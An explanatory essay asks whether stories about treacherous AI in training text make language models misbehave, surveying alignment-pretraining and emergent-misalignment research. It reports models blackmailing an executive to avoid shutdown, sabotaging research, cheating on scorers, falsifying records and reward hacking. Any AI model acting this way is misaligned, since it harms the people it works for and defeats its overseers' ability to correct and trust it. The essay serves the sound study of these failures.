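Suppose the training text includes 1,000 stories in which a computer learns that its owners will switch it off, and the computer resists in 900 of them. A model that predicts well will give resistance a probability of about 90% when a similar story reaches that point. So far, it is only predicting what a character does. But developers then turn the model into an assistant and tell it that it is an AI. If the assistant later finds an email about its own replacement, the model is again continuing a text about a computer that is about to be switched off, but its output may now be a command that a real system carries out.

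Nonfiction can also influence how models behave. Models can pick up a plain statement during training and act on it in another setting, which researchers call out-of-context learning. For example, if a model's training text often mentioned that a certain company's chatbot answers in German, the model might answer in German when told that it is that chatbot. An essay predicting that advanced AI will lie could similarly make a model more likely to lie.

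Training a model as an assistant should weaken such habits. According to the persona selection model, this training selects one character from the many that the network has learned. But that character may keep some of the treacherous machine's traits, or the network may revert to playing the machine in situations the training didn't cover.

An early version of the worry, the Waluigi effect, concerned the training of chatbots as assistants. Cleo Nardo named it after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 LessWrong post. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* defines it as the claim that training a chatbot to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite. LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect* page suggests that one cause is the "Evil All Along" plot, in which a friendly character turns out to have been the villain from the start.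 Its examples include a story that Microsoft's Bing chatbot apparently wrote about itself, in which Sydney "wanted to be free" and broke all its rules.

Suppose a polite character has a 1 in 20 chance of being a hidden villain. If hidden villains behave perfectly until they betray someone, 20 polite replies don't change that chance, but a single betrayal raises it to certainty, so a conversation can turn from good to evil but not back. If hidden villains would instead slip in one reply out of ten, 20 polite replies lower the chance to less than 1 in 150. The argument therefore depends on how well villains in the training text hide, and a long, uneventful conversation may make betrayal less likely.

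In March 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a broader claim that was easier to test. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, he argued that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about powerful models with bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on a small scale, and an AI company to then try the remedies on a large scale. One reader asked whether there was any evidence for the Waluigi effect beyond users tricking chatbots into misbehaving.

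### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested Turner's claim by training models from scratch on different text. Each model had 6.9 billion adjustable settings, small by commercial standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out documents that discussed AI or mentioned villainous non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*. This removed about 9% of the web text.

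The researchers also had other AI systems write nearly 15 million documents in which an AI faces a serious choice and behaves either well or badly. These included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film summaries. The researchers added either the good or the bad documents to ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. In further versions, they added them only in a final stage of training on 1 billion tokens, half of which came from new documents.

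The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The added documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions that came from articles and similar sources, but not those in the 1,503 that came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The last column gives results on the article questions after assistant training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

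| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good examples added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The first two rows support Turner's view, since removing text about AI made the models choose better. But the filter removed neutral reporting and safety research along with the fiction, so the comparison can't show which of them had made the models choose worse.

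The good examples had the largest effect. This effect extended to the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorized answers. Bad examples spread throughout training made little difference at first, and the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one after assistant training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. Bad examples at the end did lasting harm, so when a model encounters a text may matter as much as how often.

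Each version took about 20,000 hours on high-end chips, which was too much for the researchers to repeat the runs and see how much the results vary by chance. A model may also act differently from the answers it picks. It might pick the bad option but never carry it out in a long task, or pick the good option and still cheat when it would gain by doing so.

Stories about kind machines had much less effect than the documents in the table. In a side experiment, the researchers added public-domain fiction rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. They suspect that too much of the text was plot and scenery, or that such a small model couldn't apply a lesson from a novel to a question about shutdown.

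### Bad code and bad characters

A model can also turn hostile after training on text that doesn't mention AI. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes the experiment by Betley and colleagues that first demonstrated this. They further trained well-behaved models on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code themselves, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

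Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Neither produced the hostility. The educational comparison shows that the security holes alone were not enough to cause it. A teacher may write bad code to show a class what to avoid, but someone who slips it into a stranger's program without a warning is careless or malicious. One explanation is that training made the model more likely to act as a malicious character, and so to show that character's other traits.

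Researchers at OpenAI looked for that character inside the network. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies patterns of activity that correspond to misaligned personas, including one called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehavior. The researchers could sometimes detect a problem from this pattern before it appeared in the model's answers. A small amount of further training on harmless examples, even ones unrelated to alignment, could reverse the misalignment.

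A structure found in a model that has already gone wrong might be an effect of the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying the structure before that training and comparing it with random structures of the same size. This strengthens the case that the training brought out a bad character that was already there.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) then asked where the character came from. In four open models, they found that harmful training strengthened patterns linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those linked to being an assistant. Strengthening a single pattern could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns,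 they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

This is the most direct link so far between old stories and bad behavior in AI, but a villain doesn't have to be a machine. A model might learn treachery as well from Iago or Milton's Satan as from HAL, so it could still learn it if stories about evil AI were removed. Consistent with this, Tice and colleagues found that their examples of good AI behavior did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

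### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which AI models acted as agents in invented companies. In one version, the model's goal is to serve American interests. It reads in the company's email that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to expose such an affair unless the shutdown was called off.

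Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's own models had done this. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the company's safety training, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such behavior. Almost all of the safety training used ordinary conversations, without the email access and other tools that an agent has. They think that the model, in an unfamiliar setting, treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, "most likely" from science fiction.

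Their best clue came from a version of the test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of Claude. The good behavior was therefore tied partly to the Claude character. But the result doesn't show where the bad behavior came from, because habits left over from reward training might also appear when the name Claude isn't there to suppress them.

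Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the model's expectations with better stories. They had an AI write fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, but none of the stories were written to address blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories made misbehavior less common. Training on a larger set, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

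This seems to conflict with the failure of the rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*. But the Anthropic models were larger, and many of the stories described the character's reasons for acting well and how it handled criticism and set limits. Reasons also mattered in training examples that weren't fiction. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations like those in the test reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI thinking through its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked at least as well with a tenth of the text.

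Good stories can therefore improve a model's behavior, but this doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem, just as a person can learn good manners from a novel without having learned bad ones from another. To test the cause, Anthropic would have had to retrain the model without the science fiction, which it didn't do in this study.

The press mostly reported the claim about the cause. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic pointing to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That explanation shifts responsibility from Anthropic to novelists, even though the company chose the training text and its own researchers traced the failure to a gap in its safety training.

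The scenario may also have encouraged a dramatic response. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". A model is more likely to continue a dramatic story in a test designed to create one than in an ordinary office task.

### Stories or scores?

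The main rival explanation is that harmful behavior comes from reward training, especially on long tasks where an agent can score well by cheating. This explains the attack on Hugging Face better than science fiction does, because the agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist, which is uncommon in stories about evil machines. The high rate of cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol also looks more like a habit of chasing scores than like imitating fictional villains.

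Anthropic's evidence against this explanation is weaker than it looks. Kutasov and colleagues saw their models' behavior keep improving during reward training, and took this as a sign that such training had not caused the blackmail. But they used exercises meant to teach harmlessness, so the improvement is little evidence of what happens when a model spends months earning rewards for finishing difficult programming tasks. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

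The two explanations can also work together. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports emergent misalignment in models trained by reward as well as on examples. A 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that it can follow from reward hacking in the company's own training exercises. Rewarding an agent for cheating may strengthen a character who cheats, and many characters who cheat in the training text also lie and take revenge. In that case, the character is selected by the rewards, but its other traits come from the stories.

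To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train two models with stories about treacherous AI and two without. In each pair, one model would train on exercises that reward cheating and the other on exercises that don't. The researchers would then measure harmful behavior on unrelated tasks.

| Stories about treacherous AI | Does cheating pay in training? | If stories are the cause | If rewards are the cause | If both are necessary |
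|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | No | High | Low | Low |
| Kept | Yes | High | High | High |
| Removed | No | Low | Low | Low |
| Removed | Yes | Low | High | Low |

The second-to-last row should be low under any of the explanations, so it is a useful baseline. Tice and colleagues varied the text but did not use this kind of reward training, and their models were too small for long tasks. The full experiment would be expensive, and an AI company is in the best position to run it. Researchers would also need a version without human villains, since a low rate of harm might otherwise depend on how well they had removed the wrong stories.

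Two simpler tests would also help. Testers could save copies of a model throughout training and check when the harmful behavior appears. If it is there before reward training starts, rewards can't have created it. They could also tell the model that it is a human clerk about to lose his job. A habit learned from stories about AI should weaken in that role, while a habit of chasing scores should continue wherever there is a score to chase. On present evidence, stories are a plausible cause of the blackmail, and rewards are a better explanation for the attack on Hugging Face.

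### Scripture in the prompt

Stories about saints might improve a model's behavior, if stories about villains can worsen it. Tim Hwang's experiments, which Drexel cites, put scripture in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Prompting is a much smaller intervention than training, because it doesn't alter the model and its effect ends with the conversation.

*FaithfulBench* (2026), a study of how AI systems advise religious users, summarizes the results. Scripture raised the scores of larger models on VirtueBench, a test of virtue under pressure, but did not raise those of smaller ones. It also changed how a model played the Ultimatum Game when the model had room to deliberate. One player in the game proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The game has no religious content, so the result can't come simply from the model recognizing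 a Bible passage in the question.

Even so, a higher score with scripture than without it can't show that the text has to be scripture. Any serious text about virtue might have the same effect, as might any long passage that leads the model to answer more slowly and formally. A fair comparison would use texts of equal length, such as Marcus Aurelius, the *Analects* of Confucius, a hospital's code of ethics and a page about gardening. Drexel doesn't mention such a comparison. If Stoic texts worked as well as the Gospels, the finding would support moral instruction in general.

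Drexel also reports Hwang's estimate that leading models have already been trained on Christian writing equal to about 15 English Wikipedias, at least a hundred times the amount written about AI alignment. Stories about AI may still influence a model more than their quantity suggests, because sermons are addressed to people and a model playing an AI may draw more on text about AI. That would fit the large effect of the 1% of added documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

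### When Claude talks to Claude

Claude models have produced spiritual language without any scripture in the prompt. Anthropic described this in its May 2025 system card, a safety and capabilities report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers let two copies of a model talk to each other with little or no instruction. The conversations usually turned to philosophy and consciousness, then to gratitude and cosmic unity. Some ended in Sanskrit phrases, emoji or nearly blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to reach from many starting points, and said it had not intentionally trained the models to do this. In some tests where the models had specific tasks, including harmful ones, it appeared within 50 turns about 13% of the time.

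Feedback is probably part of the explanation. Anthropic trains Claude to be warm, curious and open to questions about its own nature. A human user would eventually change the subject, but another Claude responds to warmth with more warmth. If each message were 10% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first. The models also had plenty of mystical writing to draw on once the conversation turned that way.

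These conversations show that a small tendency in a character can grow into something its developers didn't plan. They don't show whether Claude had a religious experience, because a system trained on the writing of mystics could produce such sentences either way. They also don't show that Claude holds a belief it would act on. Researchers could test for such a belief by checking whether anything from the conversations carries over into Claude's decisions on other tasks.

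The conversations are also weak evidence against the simplest fear about stories, that tales of machine rebellion determine what an AI does when nobody gives it a task. If they did, two AIs talking alone should have plotted something. But the speakers were playing Claude, the character Anthropic had trained. Giving them other names, as Kutasov and colleagues did in the sabotage test, would be a stricter check.

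### Should writers stop telling these stories?

Some people conclude that writers should keep such material away from AI systems. One commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* thinks people who discuss misalignment online have a responsibility to stop companies from scraping what they write, while admitting no method is foolproof. Another thinks self-censorship could make little difference among trillions of other tokens.

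The second commenter is right about individual writers. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, or about one part in 77 million of a ten-trillion-token training set. Tice and colleagues spread about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples through training, equivalent to some 42,000 novels, and even those had only a modest effect. A famous story has more influence than its length suggests, because people retell it in reviews, jokes and sequels, but its author can't withdraw those retellings.

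Developers have far more control, since they decide what goes into the training text and when. The first set of stories that Kutasov and colleagues used was only about as long as a hundred novels. A company that worries about *The Terminator* can leave it out, or add better stories near the end of training, without asking writers to stop writing about evil machines.

Leaving this material out of training also has drawbacks. A model that knows nothing about deceptive AI would be less useful to researchers trying to prevent it, and would have no examples of an AI resisting temptation. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the filter alone reduced bad choices to 31%, good examples alone reduced them to 9%, and the two together reduced them to 4%, so the filter added fairly little to the good examples. The researchers see a stronger case for removing certain technical details, such as how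 developers monitor a model's reasoning, because they might help a model recognize when somebody is watching.

Silence among people would do more harm. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack describes at length how AI agents cheated and falsified records, so it would be a likely entry on any list of texts thought dangerous for AI systems to read. Without it, other developers would have had less warning about shared message boards, and legislators would have had to rely on OpenAI's version. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner himself calls self-fulfilling misalignment still "pretty hypothetical", which is a weak reason to give up reports like the Hugging Face investigation.

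People who want to dismiss warnings about AI can also use this idea. A reader who thanked Turner for opposing self-censorship expected people to use it as a "rhetorical cudgel" and claim that the real problem is the "silly speculations" of those who worry. But if a few gloomy essays could make a model act against its developers, the model would have a serious weakness, and those who had warned about misalignment would have been right to worry.

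Writers who want to help would do better to show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it than to stay silent. Many of the good examples that Tice and colleagues used do this, although the study didn't test whether this feature made the difference. *Paradise Lost* has a similar scene, which wouldn't work without Satan's speech in favor of rebellion. An angel called Abdiel listens to the speech at a meeting in the night, argues against it in front of everyone and walks out alone.
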